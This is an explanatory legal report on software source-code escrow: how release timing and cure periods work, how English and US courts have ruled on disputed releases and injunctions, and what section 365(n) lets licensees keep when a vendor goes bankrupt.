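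Demand release saves the laboratory seven months in a contested case, but it doesn't shorten the first 61 days, because the laboratory has no right to the code until the cure periods have ended. A licensee that negotiates demand release can still lose much of its benefit through a definition elsewhere in the contract.

Depending on its wording, a cure period can expose the licensee to a dispute as well as a delay. The cure period that Baldia recommends to vendors starts only once a release condition has occurred. Adding it to a demand-release clause would in effect bring back the waiting period. It might also bring back the dispute, because somebody has to decide whether the vendor's repair works. One sample clause in *The Purpose of Software Escrow* gives the vendor two weeks, and up to two months if it needs longer and is "diligent in completing the cure". That is reasonable for a difficult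 fault, but the parties can easily disagree about diligence.

Exari's wording does not clearly require the second 30 days to follow the first, so the laboratory could send both notices on day 0 and argue that the two periods run at the same time. If the argument succeeded, the wait would be a month shorter. In a better draft, a single notice would start a single cure period.

### Whether the licensee can wait that long

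How long a business can tolerate a critical fault depends on what the software does and whether people can do the work by hand. A company whose payroll program miscalculates one rare deduction could correct it by hand for a year. The laboratory might check every label against the patient's record for a few days, at considerable expense, but it could hardly keep that up safely for nine months.

Even 61 days is far too long to wait for software needed this urgently, so the laboratory needs a manual procedure or a temporary substitute from the first day, whatever its escrow agreement provides. If it can install a replacement within a year, as in the earlier example, a release after nine months may not help much either. The code is most useful to a licensee that can get by for some months but would need years to replace the program.

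Resolving disputes faster would save the laboratory more time than shortening the objection period. Cutting that period from 20 business days to ten would save two weeks, while replacing a six-month arbitration with an expert who decides in 14 days would save more than five months. The older NCC contract provided for such an expert, whose decision was final except for manifest error, but it allowed more time if 14 days was not practicable. Escode still uses independent experts. If either side objects to the expert Escode appoints, the two sides have seven days to agree on another, after which Escode asks an arbitration institution to choose.

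An expert is well suited to deciding whether a program prints the right labels. It is harder to decide in two weeks whether the vendor could lawfully suspend support because the laboratory had not paid its bill, and a mistake might be final. Faster arbitration is a possible compromise. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* describes an AI arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association that cuts a 60-to-75-day procedure to about 30 to 45 days. Even the slower procedure would bring the laboratory's contested release forward by more than three months.

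Baldia recommends shorter response times for critical software, and immediate access where the vendor acts in bad faith or files for bankruptcy. She also advises letting either side seek an injunction, an urgent court order, when the software needs immediate maintenance. The laboratory could then ask a judge for the code while the arbitration continued, but it would have to persuade the judge that it could not wait.

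## How have courts ruled when a release was disputed?

Courts have rarely had to decide whether a licensee was entitled to escrowed source code. The law firm Fieldfisher calls such cases "as instructive as they are rare", and *Giving meaning to source code escrow agreements* also noted their scarcity in 2015. Arbitration and settlement probably explain much of this, since neither usually ends in a public judgment. In each of the two most useful rulings, FilmFlex v Piksel in England and Exari v Amazon in the United States, a single trial judge interpreted one set of contracts. Other judges may find these rulings persuasive but do not have to follow them.

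### FilmFlex v Piksel: two contracts with different lists

FilmFlex supplied film-streaming services to companies such as Virgin Media and TalkTalk, using a platform that Piksel had designed and built and still maintained. Under their services agreement of June 2012, Piksel owned the code it had written before 24 June 2011, while FilmFlex owned what Piksel wrote for it after that and had a permanent licence to use and modify the older code. FilmFlex paid Piksel more than £7 million over the whole project.

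The services agreement provided for an escrow with NCC and listed five release conditions:

- termination of the services agreement by either side, or a material or persistent breach by Piksel
- termination of the escrow agreement by NCC
- Piksel's insolvency
- a change of control of Piksel
- FilmFlex's appointment of another company to work on the platform

The last of these gave FilmFlex unusual power, because it could meet the condition whenever it liked by hiring somebody.

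The escrow agreement followed in November 2012, on NCC's standard printed terms. It allowed release if Piksel entered a formal insolvency procedure, closed the relevant business, transferred the code to a company that did not adopt the escrow agreement, or materially breached its duty to keep the software up to date. Hiring another developer was not a release condition. Morgan Lewis warns customers about this mismatch, and nobody seems to have noticed it at the time.

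In September 2014 FilmFlex asked for the code written since June 2011 and received a file that it considered useless. In November it hired another developer, Aditi Technologies, and asked for the code for the whole platform. Piksel refused. Its barrister argued that FilmFlex could get the code only through the escrow agreement ("escrow or nothing") and that none of the release events in that agreement had occurred.

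FilmFlex conceded that it could not demand the code from NCC directly, because NCC had to release it at FilmFlex's request only if an event on the printed list occurred. But FilmFlex argued that Piksel had to join it in instructing NCC to release the code, or had to hand over a copy itself. In 2015, Mrs Justice Rose in the High Court agreed with both arguments. She found three routes to the code, each sufficient on its own.

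#### The vendor's duty to consent

Rose began with the five release conditions in the services agreement. She held that the escrow agreement contained at least an implied term requiring NCC to release the code if FilmFlex and Piksel jointly told it to. The two companies were free to agree on when they would do so, and they had done that in the services agreement. Joint instructions are normally a way to settle a dispute, but once FilmFlex hired Aditi, the services agreement required Piksel to consent to the release.

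Piksel argued that the five conditions only recorded what the parties then expected the escrow agreement to include, and that the different contract they signed later should prevail over the earlier one. Rose rejected this on the evidence. Both companies already had NCC's printed terms while negotiating the services agreement, and nothing showed that they had ever discussed the difference between the two lists. Giving up the longer list would have been a "substantial surrender" by FilmFlex. It would also have made little sense for FilmFlex to keep its right to hire another developer but lose the code the developer would need.

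The judge thought the lists did not really conflict. One governed what Piksel and FilmFlex owed each other, and the other governed when FilmFlex could go to NCC on its own. If they did conflict, she would have preferred the list the parties had written for themselves. She relied on a House of Lords case in which Lord Bingham called it common sense to give more weight to terms the parties chose than to printed terms devised for many situations. The escrow agreement was a good example of such a printed form. It still provided for the death of the vendor, although Piksel was a company, and it warranted that Piksel owned all the deposited code, which was untrue.

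The preference for bespoke terms was thus a fallback in Rose's reasoning, though the general principle has much higher authority than her judgment. A licensee should not rely on it too heavily. If the parties had negotiated NCC's list of release events and struck out the hiring of another developer, Piksel's argument would have been far stronger. This route also works only if a court can order the vendor to sign. If Piksel had been dissolved, FilmFlex would have needed an event on NCC's list, which did cover insolvency and closure.

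#### Why "access" meant a copy

A separate clause gave FilmFlex "access" to the source code on request throughout the agreement. Piksel said this only let FilmFlex inspect NCC's copy, perhaps to check that it was up to date, or at most look at the code on Piksel's own servers.

Rose thought it would be odd and cumbersome for an escrow agent to have to let a licensee's engineers examine its servers at any time. The right of access also ran throughout the agreement, whereas Piksel had 60 days from the start to make the deposit. The meaning of "access" depends on what the thing is and what it is for, and Rose accepted the comparison FilmFlex's barrister made with hotel guests, who may swim in a pool they have access to as well as look at it.

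The contract defined source code to include the documentation needed to use, reproduce, modify and enhance the software. Nobody could do those things by looking at about three million lines of code on someone else's screen. FilmFlex's expert, a professor of computing, testified that the only commercially realistic method was to change the source code and recompile it, and Piksel did not challenge him. FilmFlex was therefore entitled to a copy whenever it asked.

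Rose's reading depended heavily on that definition. A contract that gave access "for the purpose of verifying the deposit" would probably produce the opposite result. The ruling helps licensees with vague clauses, but FilmFlex would have avoided the argument if its clause had included the word "copy".

#### A right implied from the licence

Rose also held that, even if the access clause had not entitled FilmFlex to a copy of the source code, FilmFlex would have had an implied right to one because it owned the newer code and held a licence for the older code. The licence allowed FilmFlex to modify the software, which it could not sensibly do without the source code.

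Piksel answered that owning the rights in a work does not entitle the owner to the object itself, just as a painter who sells a painting keeps the copyright but cannot demand the canvas back. Rose found the comparison unhelpful because source code is not a physical thing, and Piksel could send a copy without losing anything from its own systems. FilmFlex had the right to copy the code but had no access to it, so Piksel had to supply a copy.

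This part of the judgment may have the widest effect, because many licensees have some right to modify their software, but it is also the part other judges might most easily limit to the facts of this case. FilmFlex owned some of the code, had paid for its development, and had an express right to buy similar services from anyone else. An ordinary licensee who may only run the object code has nothing comparable. Piksel objected that FilmFlex's reading would have let the customer take the code the day after signing and never pay for any development. Rose didn't need to decide that point, but she thought a vendor might sensibly accept the risk in the hope of a long relationship.

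#### What "delivery up" required

The parties disagreed about what it means to "deliver up" something intangible, so Rose defined it. Piksel had to provide the code in a form that FilmFlex could keep, revise separately from Piksel's copy, and pass to a third party without Piksel's further involvement. Piksel could send it by email or on a memory stick.

The last part of the definition matters because a licensee often needs a contractor to do the work. Some licences expressly allow this. The licence for a program called TopAir, described in Pinsent Masons' *IBS Technologies (Pvt) Limited v APM Technologies SA And Another*, let the customer give the source code to any suitably qualified maintenance specialist if the developer became insolvent. If a licence confined the code to the customer's own staff, a small business might have nobody who could use it.

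### Exari v Amazon: two places to argue

Exari was to provide Amazon with an automated system for assembling contracts. Amazon had avoided FilmFlex's problem because the release conditions in its licence matched those in the escrow paperwork almost word for word. Both allowed release if Exari committed a substantial breach and failed to cure it. But the licence gave courts in King County, Washington, exclusive jurisdiction over disputes, while the escrow agreement with Iron Mountain required arbitration in Boston.

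Exari gave notice ending the contract on 5 February 2015 and stopped providing services. The next day Amazon gave notice of breach and said it intended to seek the code. On 9 March Exari sued Amazon in the federal court in Seattle for breach of contract and copyright infringement. Two days later Amazon began an arbitration in Boston, seeking a ruling that Exari was in breach and an order that Iron Mountain release the code. Amazon also asked the Seattle court to declare that it was entitled to the code. Each company then tried to stop the other's case.

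Amazon began arbitration 33 days after its notice, which suggests it thought the contract's two 30-day cure periods ran at the same time. The court did not have to decide whether they did.

Judge Pechman held that the dispute belonged in court because it arose under the licence, which was the contract allegedly breached, even though the same breach would also be a release condition under the escrow agreement. Amazon's best argument was that the escrow agreement's arbitration clause covered any dispute about "the rights or obligations of any Party". She refused to apply those words to the parties' rights under every contract between them, because the escrow agreement would then "swallow" the licence.

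She then had to decide which case should go first. Under the appeal-court precedent she applied, a court should pause its own case only if the claims for arbitration predominate or if the case's outcome will depend on the arbitrator's decision. She expected the arbitration to depend on the lawsuit instead, because an arbitrator could hardly order release for breach until somebody had decided whether Exari had broken the licence. On 9 July 2015 she therefore let Exari's lawsuit proceed, suspended Amazon's request for a declaration, and ruled that the outcome of any arbitration must await her decision.

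The order left open who was at fault and whether Amazon would ever receive the code. Five months after Exari stopped providing services, Amazon had learned only that its request would have to wait until the breach claim was decided. The delay would have been just as long even if Exari had plainly been at fault.

The reasoning is persuasive as a way to prevent two tribunals from reaching opposite conclusions about the same breach. But it is hard on the licensee, because escrow arbitration is supposed to decide quickly whether the code should be released, while the lawsuit must also resolve damages and, in this case, copyright. Another judge might reasonably give the broad arbitration clause more effect. Amazon's experience supports Štorha's warning about conflicting forum clauses.

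The problem is probably worst for release conditions based on breach. An arbitrator can decide whether a vendor has filed for bankruptcy or announced an end to support without deciding who broke the licence. FilmFlex's condition was this simpler kind, since everyone agreed that it had hired Aditi. The court could therefore treat the case as a question of interpretation and hold an expedited trial, and FilmFlex got its judgment within about four months of applying.

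### Getting the code before the trial

Even four months may be too long for a licensee whose software has failed. In England, the licensee can ask for an interim injunction, which applies until the trial. Most of the English requests for source code have come from customers who wanted it directly from the vendor rather than an escrow agent. But a licensee blocked by a contrary instruction needs much the same order, except that it would require the vendor to consent to the release.

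Mrs Justice O'Farrell set out the test for interim decisions in the High Court case *Transparently Limited v Growth Capital Ventures Limited* (2022). A judge asks whether there is a serious question to be tried and whether damages would adequately compensate either side if the interim decision turned out to be wrong. If damages would be inadequate, the judge considers the balance of convenience, meaning which side stands to suffer more.

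An order to hand over code is *mandatory*, because it tells the vendor to do something rather than to refrain from something. For such orders judges also apply principles from a 1993 software case, Nottingham Building Society v Eurodynamics:

- The main aim is to take the course with the least risk of injustice if it proves to be wrong.
- An order to act may carry more of that risk than an order to refrain.
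- The risk falls if the judge feels "a high degree of assurance" that the customer will win at trial.
- Even without that assurance, the judge may grant the order if refusing it would risk sufficiently greater injustice.

The Court of Appeal approved these principles in 1998, so the test has a much firmer basis than Rose's reading of FilmFlex's contract. How it applies to source code still varies greatly from case to case.

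#### A customer that had not met its own conditions

Transparently had hired Growth Capital Ventures (GCV) to build an online platform for divorce negotiations. The price was £339,600, with £200,030 payable in cash and the rest in Transparently shares. Transparently paid the cash but complained that the software was late, incomplete and full of faults. GCV blamed changes in what Transparently wanted, and stopped work in spring 2021. Transparently ended the contract that October and demanded the source code.

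The contract required GCV to hand over the code on termination "for any reason", but only once Transparently had paid the outstanding invoices and issued the shares. Transparently had not issued the shares, and it argued that GCV had not shown that its work was worth the full amount. O'Farrell replied that the contract tied payment to the agreed cost of the work, not its value. Transparently therefore had no right to the code yet, and its claim failed at the first step of the test.

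She considered the remaining steps anyway. Transparently said that it would not survive without the code, but it had produced no management accounts and little evidence that it could not raise money elsewhere. It had also put figures on its losses, including more than £19 million in future profits, which suggested that damages could compensate it. GCV was less likely to be compensated, because Transparently said it had no money to pay damages if the order proved wrong. Transparently could in any case issue the shares, take the code and challenge the share issue later.

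The law firm DLA Piper advises customers to agree on different handover rules for different kinds of termination (*TCC sees through claim for mandatory injunction to deliver up software*, 2022). This is good advice for escrow too, because a licensee may prove that a release condition has been met and still be unable to get the code if another clause first requires it to pay a disputed bill.

#### A customer facing liquidation

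Pinsent Masons' *Psychometric Services Limited v Merant International Limited* describes a 2001 case with the opposite result. Psychometric Services ran recruitment tests and had hired Merant to put them online. It had paid more than £700,000, and Merant claimed another £960,000. Both companies agreed that the software was defective. Psychometric needed the source code so that another developer could repair it. Merant admitted that it was keeping the code as its only means of getting paid.

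Mr Justice Laddie did not think a promise of "software deliverables" would normally include source code. But another clause gave Psychometric a licence to use and copy the source code, and a third allowed it to change developers after a minimum payment, a right that would be pointless if the new developer could not work on the program. He considered the claim arguable and then considered the consequences.

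Both sides accepted that Psychometric would probably go into liquidation without the code. Merant would then not be paid its £960,000. If Psychometric received the code, Merant would have some chance of recovering the money from a working business. Laddie ordered Merant to hand over a copy and did not require security from Psychometric, because it had none to offer.

Transparently also said it was close to collapse, but it had weaker evidence and a contract that made its right conditional. O'Farrell distinguished the earlier cases mainly because the contractual right in them was stronger. She added that in the Nottingham case the vendor had been insolvent and could not have paid damages.

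Pinsent Masons points out that, under Laddie's approach, Psychometric might have been refused the code if it had been richer. Its financial weakness helped it because Merant had no more to lose. Laddie could have weighed the case quite differently if Merant had feared that a competitor would learn its methods.

#### A customer that was right but had to wait

This happened to FilmFlex two months before its trial. In *Filmflex Movies Ltd v Piksel Ltd* (High Court, 2014), FilmFlex asked for the code to go to Aditi immediately so that Aditi could judge whether the platform would support a new service for Virgin Media. FilmFlex offered not to receive the code itself until the court had decided who was entitled to it.

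Mr Justice Barling refused. FilmFlex had already estimated that a replacement platform would cost $2.5 million and moving its customers another $600,000, and had put its lost profit from the Virgin Media work at more than £2 million over five years. The judge saw no great difficulty in compensating such losses. Piksel could pay, since its latest accounts showed net assets of more than £22 million.

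Piksel's possible loss was much harder to measure. Aditi was at least a potential competitor, and its engineers could not "unlearn" methods that Piksel had developed over ten years. FilmFlex had a confidentiality agreement with Aditi, but Piksel was not a party to it. Barling doubted that anyone could police what a competitor did with such knowledge. He also thought FilmFlex had exaggerated the urgency, having first emphasised a presentation at a Las Vegas trade show.

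The later judgment found for FilmFlex on every ground it had argued. Barling may still have been right to refuse the interim order, because he had agreed to assume only that FilmFlex had an arguable case and knew that a full hearing was near. But his refusal shows that an interim application may do little for a licensee with a good claim against a solvent vendor. The vendor's ability to pay damages counts against an early order, as does the licensee's plan to give the code to an experienced contractor that competes with the vendor.

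The medical laboratory in the earlier examples might do better, because money is a poor remedy for patients who receive the wrong results, but it would still have to show a strong right to the code. O'Farrell stressed that a judge at this stage does not hold a "mini trial" of disputed facts, so a release condition based on a dated fault report would help the laboratory more than one based on inadequate support.

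### Clauses and orders that may avoid the delay

A contract can also weaken the vendor's argument that damages are enough. The High Court's *TP Global Operations Limited (trading as 1Global) v Insightful Technology Limited* (2024) concerned stored financial records rather than source code, but the supplier was likewise attaching disputed conditions to their return. The parties had agreed in their contract that damages alone "may not be an adequate remedy" and that each side could seek an injunction. Judge Pelling held that this clause was "fatal" to the supplier's argument on damages. He also rejected the argument because he thought the customer's losses would be difficult to prove.

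A licensee should probably ask for such a clause, since it has little downside. It might not have helped FilmFlex, because Barling also relied on the harm to Piksel and the exaggerated urgency. If the clause is mutual, as it was in the 2024 case, the vendor can also use it when seeking an injunction to stop a release. Pelling's ruling is another decision by a single judge, and it concerned data that the contract said belonged to the customer, whereas a vendor that still owns its code has a better reason to resist handing it over.

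Some licensees may benefit more from an order that keeps the vendor working. SCL's *Mandatory Injunctions in IT Disputes* (2004) describes a software distributor whose developer had ended their contract on disputed grounds and refused to correct faults for the distributor's customers. The judge made clear he would order the developer to resume support until trial, and the parties then agreed to an order. He was impressed that they had worked together successfully before and that the developer would be paid as usual.

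The same article reports a 2003 case, Youatwork v Motivano, in which a vendor had secretly moved its customer's website from an outside host to its own offices. Mr Justice Neuberger ordered the vendor to move it back, although the vendor said this would take six to eight weeks. Judges are more willing to order a party to undo a recent wrongful act than to order new performance. A customer may therefore find it easier to get an order against a vendor that has suddenly cut off a working service than against one that has let its support decline over two years.

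Judges have traditionally hesitated to order continuing work because they do not want to supervise it. An order to hand over code needs less supervision because the vendor has to act only once, and Laddie saw none of the usual objections in Psychometric's case. The SCL article took the optimistic view that English courts were becoming more willing to grant both kinds of order. Lawyers who had acted in the two software cases wrote it, and the refusals in 2014 and 2022 suggest that the change was smaller than they hoped.

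### When the contract does not provide for the release

A licensee cannot count on a judge to add a release right that the contract lacks, even when the vendor is insolvent. Bluberi, a Canadian maker of casino gaming machines, had licensed software to AGS, with the source code in escrow. Bluberi entered insolvency proceedings in Quebec in 2015 and obtained US recognition of them in March 2016. Three days later, AGS sought an order compelling Bluberi to perform, so that AGS could obtain the escrowed code. It relied on section 365(n)(4), which lets a licensee request performance while the bankrupt vendor has not yet rejected the licence.

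In *In re Bluberi Gaming Technologies Inc., et al* (2016), Judge Barnes of the US Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused AGS's request. He held that the provision requires only the performance that the contract provides for, and that AGS had not established that its contract provided for what it was seeking. By then, AGS alone had filed more than 1,000 pages in the dispute.

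## What does section 365(n) let a licensee keep when the vendor goes bankrupt?

After a bankrupt vendor rejects a software licence, section 365(n) lets the licensee keep using the software and obtain any source code that its contracts already entitle it to. In return, the licensee must keep paying for the licence and give up some of its claims against the vendor. The vendor does not have to maintain the software. The licensee's rights under section 365(n) all depend on what its contracts say, which is why AGS lost in the Bluberi case. Congress wrote the section in response to a 1985 decision about a metal-coating process.

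### How Lubrizol lost its licence

In July 1982 Richmond Metal Finishers (RMF) gave Lubrizol a non-exclusive licence to use its metal coating process. RMF filed for chapter 11 in August 1983. Lubrizol had agreed not to use the process before May 1983 and had never used it. RMF asked the bankruptcy court to let it reject the licence so that it could sell the process or license it to others on better terms.

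The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit decided the case in March 1985, and the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Judicial Panel* (2018) reprints the opinion. Judge Phillips applied a two-step test. The court first asks whether the contract is executory and then whether rejecting it would benefit the bankrupt company.

The licence passed the first step because both sides still had duties to perform. RMF had to tell Lubrizol about any new licensee, match any lower royalty it offered, and defend infringement suits. Lubrizol had to report its sales, keep its books open to inspection and protect RMF's secrets. A duty only to pay fixed sums would not have been enough. Most software licences meet this test just as easily, according to the law firm Finnegan.

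At the second step Phillips deferred to RMF's business judgment, which a court should accept unless the company acted in bad faith or grossly abused its discretion. The process was RMF's main asset, and its president testified that removing Lubrizol's rights would make the process easier to sell. Lubrizol did not contest this evidence. Raymond points out that the harm to the licensee does not count at either step. In 1983 a bankruptcy court in Washington state had refused to let a vendor reject a licence because losing it would have ruined a profitable licensee, but Phillips held that courts could not weigh such harm.

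Phillips held that after rejection Lubrizol could claim only money damages and would keep no right to the process, though the trial judge had assumed it would keep some. Even a clause allowing Lubrizol to continue using the process after a breach by RMF would not have helped. He admitted that such rulings imposed "serious burdens" on licensees and could have "a general chilling effect" on dealings with businesses in financial difficulty. But Congress had not given technology licensees the special protection it had given tenants and workers with union contracts.

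For a software customer this was worse than losing maintenance, because the trustee could take away the right to run the program at all. Source code from an escrow agent is of little use to a business that no longer has a licence for it.

The U.S. Congress responded in 1988 with Public Law 100-506, which added section 365(n). The Senate's report, as Raymond quotes it, said the courts had imposed a burden that Congress "never intended". But the House report, *H.Rep. No. 100-1012* (1988), said courts had treated these licences properly, like any other executory contract, and that the intellectual property community was now asking for special protection. So it was unclear whether section 365(n) corrected a mistake about rejection or made an exception to a sound rule. The Supreme Court did not settle the point until 2019.

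### Which licences the statute covers

Section 365(n) applies only to licences of "intellectual property", which the Bankruptcy Code defines by a list. Meisler, Ziff and colleagues (2010), in *Rejection of Intellectual Property License Agreements Under Section 365(n)*, set it out:

- trade secrets
- inventions, processes, designs and plants protected under US patent law
- patent applications
- plant varieties
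- works of authorship protected under US copyright law
- mask works, the layouts of computer chips

Source code usually qualifies as both a copyrighted work and a trade secret. The trade secret category is useful to a foreign licensee because, unlike the patent and copyright categories, it does not refer to a US statute. Commentators disagree about whether the definition covers foreign patents and copyrights. Even if it does, a court in another country might not apply section 365(n) to a vendor that is insolvent there.

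Congress deliberately left trademarks out of section 365(n). A trademark owner has to police the quality of the goods sold under the mark, and Congress did not want to burden a bankrupt company with that continuing work. The omission hardly affects a hospital that runs a program internally, but it could be serious for a company that resells the program under the vendor's brand.

### Keeping the licence or ending it

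If the trustee rejects the licence, paragraph (n)(1) gives the licensee a choice. One option is to treat the contract as terminated, if the rejection is a serious enough breach to justify this under the contract or other law. The licensee then stops paying, loses the software and claims damages along with the other creditors.

Alternatively, the licensee can keep its rights to the intellectual property "as such rights existed immediately before the case commenced". It keeps them for the rest of the contract and for any extension it can claim as of right. If its licence is exclusive, it can also enforce that exclusivity, but it cannot force the vendor to keep its other promises.

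The statute sets no deadline or form for this choice, which can lead to disputes. EI International had agreed to supply customised software to a power plant run by Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility. EI delivered deficient software, filed for chapter 11 and rejected the contract. Ontario Hydro claimed $3,631,533, including about $1.8 million for correcting the software and $1.4 million for lost benefits or profits. It wanted Ontario law to decide its damages, as the contract provided. EI relied on section 365(n), because a licensee that keeps its rights under that section gives up certain claims.

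In *In Re EI International*, Judge Hagan (1991) applied US bankruptcy law and treated the contract as terminated because Ontario Hydro, though it had kept the software, had never formally chosen to retain its rights. He also held that EI's rejection had removed the contract's generous damages clause. This limited Ontario Hydro to the out-of-pocket costs it had incurred before the bankruptcy filing. It could accept a claim of $176,752 or ask for another hearing.

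Meisler and colleagues cite the case as an example of a court using section 365(n) to protect a Canadian software licence. They seem to have misread it, since the judge treated the licence as terminated. A safer lesson is that a licensee who wants to keep its rights should tell the trustee in writing, rather than assume that continuing to run the program is enough.

### What the licensee has to pay

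Under paragraph (n)(2), the trustee must let the licensee exercise the rights it has kept, and the licensee must make "all royalty payments due under such contract". The licensee also gives up any right of *set-off*, so it cannot deduct what the vendor owes it from what it owes the vendor. It also gives up any claim arising from the contract under section 503(b), which covers the expenses of running the estate. Those expenses get priority over the vendor's ordinary debts.

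A licensee that lost $40,000 because of poor support in April therefore cannot subtract that loss from the licence fee in May. It can still file an ordinary claim for breach, but in a typical bankruptcy ordinary creditors may receive only "cents on the dollar" (Justice Kagan, *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC*, 2019).

The statute doesn't define "royalty". In the leading case, Prize Frize granted an exclusive licence to make and sell its french fry vending machine on 6 March 1991 and filed for chapter 11 six days later. The contract set a licence fee of $1.25 million, with $300,000 payable within ten days and the rest at $50,000 a month. It also required the licensee to pay what it called royalties, which were percentages of the licensee's sales and other income. Encino Business Management, which had taken over the licence, stopped paying the monthly fee that September, alleging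 a design defect that suspended its payments under the contract.

Prize Frize then asked the court to approve its rejection of the licence and require Encino to choose whether to keep it. The court ordered that, to keep the licence, Encino had to pay $350,000 in overdue fees within seven days and another $400,000 in monthly instalments, with no set-off. Encino chose to keep it but appealed, arguing that only the percentage payments were royalties.

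Writing for the Ninth Circuit, Judge Noonan (1994) held in *In Re Prize Frize, Inc* that the monthly fees were royalties too, because Encino paid them to use the technology. The parties' "choice of names" could not change this. Encino had produced no evidence of the defect. It also argued that part of the fee paid for duties that Prize Frize no longer had to perform, such as defending infringement suits, but Noonan refused to consider this argument because Encino had not raised it in the lower courts.

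Raymond quotes a 1994 article by Patrick Law, who noticed that in both of these early cases the bankrupt vendor had used section 365(n) to force a choice on its licensee. Law thought this did not serve Congress's purpose of encouraging investment in intellectual property, though he expected the statute to help in most licensing relationships. Encino could at least keep a technology it valued by paying the agreed price, whereas Lubrizol could not have kept its licence however much it paid.

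#### Why maintenance should have its own price

The question Encino raised too late matters a great deal in software, because one annual fee often covers both the licence and support. Suppose a company pays $120,000 a year for a licence and $30,000 for maintenance, and the vendor's trustee rejects the contract with four years left. The company keeps the licence and hires a contractor to maintain the program for the same $30,000 a year.

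If the contract prices the two items separately, the company should owe the estate only $120,000 a year, because the other $30,000 pays for work the vendor has stopped doing, not for the use of intellectual property. If the contract has a single fee of $150,000 "for the software and support", the trustee can argue that the whole amount is a royalty. The table assumes that the trustee wins this argument, that ordinary creditors receive ten cents on the dollar, and that the company claims the value of the maintenance it paid for and never received.

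| Cost over four years | Separate prices | Single fee |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to the vendor's estate | $480,000 | $600,000 |
| Payments to the contractor | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Recovery on the claim for lost maintenance | None needed | –$12,000 |
| Net cost | $600,000 | $708,000 |

The single fee costs the company $108,000 more, although both contracts had the same price before the bankruptcy. The loss would be larger if the contractor charged more than the vendor had, which is likely because the contractor would have to learn an unfamiliar program.

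The trustee would not necessarily win. Noonan left the question open, and a company that raised it promptly, with the vendor's own price list as evidence, would have a better case than Encino did. Meisler and colleagues also describe Quad Systems, an unpublished 2001 decision in which the judge suggested that a licensee need not perform duties so closely tied to the vendor's abandoned ones that enforcing them would be unfair. But they think a licensee will probably have to pay the full amount if the contract does not divide it. In Centura Software, the licensee lost the use of a trademark and still had to pay the full royalty.

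The licensee might also argue for *recoupment*, which resembles set-off but reduces a debt because of losses arising from the same transaction. Section 365(n) makes the licensee waive set-off but does not mention recoupment, so Meisler and colleagues consider it arguable that the right survives. They add that the trustee could respond that courts often use the two terms interchangeably, and that elsewhere in section 365 Congress expressly let tenants deduct their losses from the rent. A licensee would therefore be unwise to budget on the assumption that recoupment will be available.

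Pricing the licence and maintenance separately in the original contract costs much less than litigation. The prices should be realistic, because a court that looks past the parties' labels might not accept a split of $20,000 for the licence and $130,000 for maintenance.

### How the licensee obtains the source code

The right to run a program does not by itself give the licensee the materials to repair it. Under paragraph (n)(3), if the licensee has chosen to keep its rights and makes a written request, the trustee must hand over any of the intellectual property it holds. The trustee also must not interfere with the licensee's rights to the intellectual property, including any right to obtain it "from another entity", which in an escrow is the agent.

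Both duties apply only as far as the licence, or an "agreement supplementary to such contract", provides. The Senate's report illustrates this phrase with an example, which Raymond quotes, of a separate escrow agreement that provides for release if the vendor becomes unable or unwilling to supply the product. The licensee keeps its rights under both the licence and the escrow agreement, even if the trustee has rejected both.

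The statute also protects rights to an "embodiment" of the intellectual property, meaning a physical or recorded form of it. The report's examples include prototypes, genetic material and "computer program source codes". The last example helps the licensee, because a trustee might otherwise argue that a licence to the copyright gave no right to a copy of the source code.

The report is evidence of what Congress meant but is not law, so lawyers often write the link into the contract. Adams Drafting's *Licenses and Bankruptcy* recommends a sentence stating that the parties intend the other contract to be "an agreement supplementary to" the licence, as section 365(n) uses that phrase. *Drafting Exercises*, a collection of sample clauses, puts a similar acknowledgement in the escrow agreement. This wording removes an argument the trustee might make if the escrow agreement had different parties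 or a much later date than the licence, as in FilmFlex's case.

Meisler and colleagues point out that paragraph (n)(1) stops the licensee from compelling performance of "such contract", meaning the licence, but doesn't clearly extend this ban to supplementary agreements. On a literal reading, a vendor that had promised maintenance in a supplementary contract might have to keep providing it. They found no licensee that had tried to enforce such a promise this way. A judge would probably resist this reading, since Congress plainly did not want bankrupt vendors to keep working for their licensees after rejection.

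#### Before the trustee has decided

A trustee may take a long time to accept or reject a licence. In a chapter 11 case, the trustee usually has until the court confirms the reorganisation plan, according to Raymond. A licensee whose software is failing could not wait that long, so paragraph (n)(4) protects the licensee "unless and until" the trustee rejects the licence.

If the licensee asks in writing, the trustee must either perform the contract or hand over the intellectual property the trustee holds, but only to the extent the contracts provide. The trustee must also not interfere with the licensee's right to obtain the property from someone else.

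Raymond argues from the provision's grammar that a trustee cannot keep the escrow closed just by performing the contract. "Or" separates performance from delivery, but "and" introduces the duty not to interfere, so that duty applies whichever option the trustee takes. The Senate's report fits the opposite reading better, because it describes the paragraph as applying when the trustee fails to perform.

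Raymond's reading fits the text better, but the difference may be small in practice. If the release condition is a failure of support and the trustee is providing support, the licensee has no contractual right to the code, so the trustee has no such right to interfere with. The two readings lead to different results if the condition can occur while support continues, as with a change of ownership. Raymond doubts that a licensee should get special protection once the trustee has formally assumed the licence and is performing it.

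*Drafting Exercises* includes a clause that follows the order of the statute. When a bankruptcy case begins, the vendor must deliver the material on request unless it chooses to keep performing all its obligations. If it has not delivered the material by the time it rejects the licence, it must do so then, on request. This gives the trustee a reason to keep the engineers at work.

### What the filing date fixes

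Section 365(n) lets a licensee keep its rights only "as such rights existed immediately before the case commenced." According to the Senate's report, a licensee can claim an embodiment such as source code only if the parties agreed before the bankruptcy that the licensee would have access to it, and only if it physically existed on the day of the filing.

Suppose the medical laboratory's software vendor files for chapter 11 on 1 June and rejects the licence on 1 September. The vendor deposited version 6 with the escrow agent in April. It finished version 7 in May but never deposited it, and it finished version 8 in July.

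If a release condition has occurred, the laboratory can collect version 6 from the agent. Version 7 also existed on 1 June and the trustee holds it, so the laboratory can ask the trustee for it. The request will succeed only if the contracts entitled the laboratory to the current version, not just the deposited one. Vendors in financial trouble probably neglect their deposits, which is a good reason to include such a right.

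It is harder to say whether the laboratory can keep version 8. Two of the decisions that Meisler and colleagues discuss limit licensees to the technology as it stood on the filing date. The judge in Centura Software excluded only upgrades made after rejection, which would let the laboratory have version 8. The statute's wording favours the filing date, but there are practical reasons to prefer the rejection date, since a licensee may have built improvements made between the two dates into its own products and will have paid full royalties throughout. Converting the case from chapter 11 to chapter 7 (liquidation) does not change the filing date.

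Rejection ends the vendor's duty to provide updates, training, testing and engineering support, so no court would give the laboratory a version 9 that the vendor had only planned. According to the House report quoted by Meisler and colleagues, the trustee would have essentially no duties after rejection except to turn over existing technology and permit its use.

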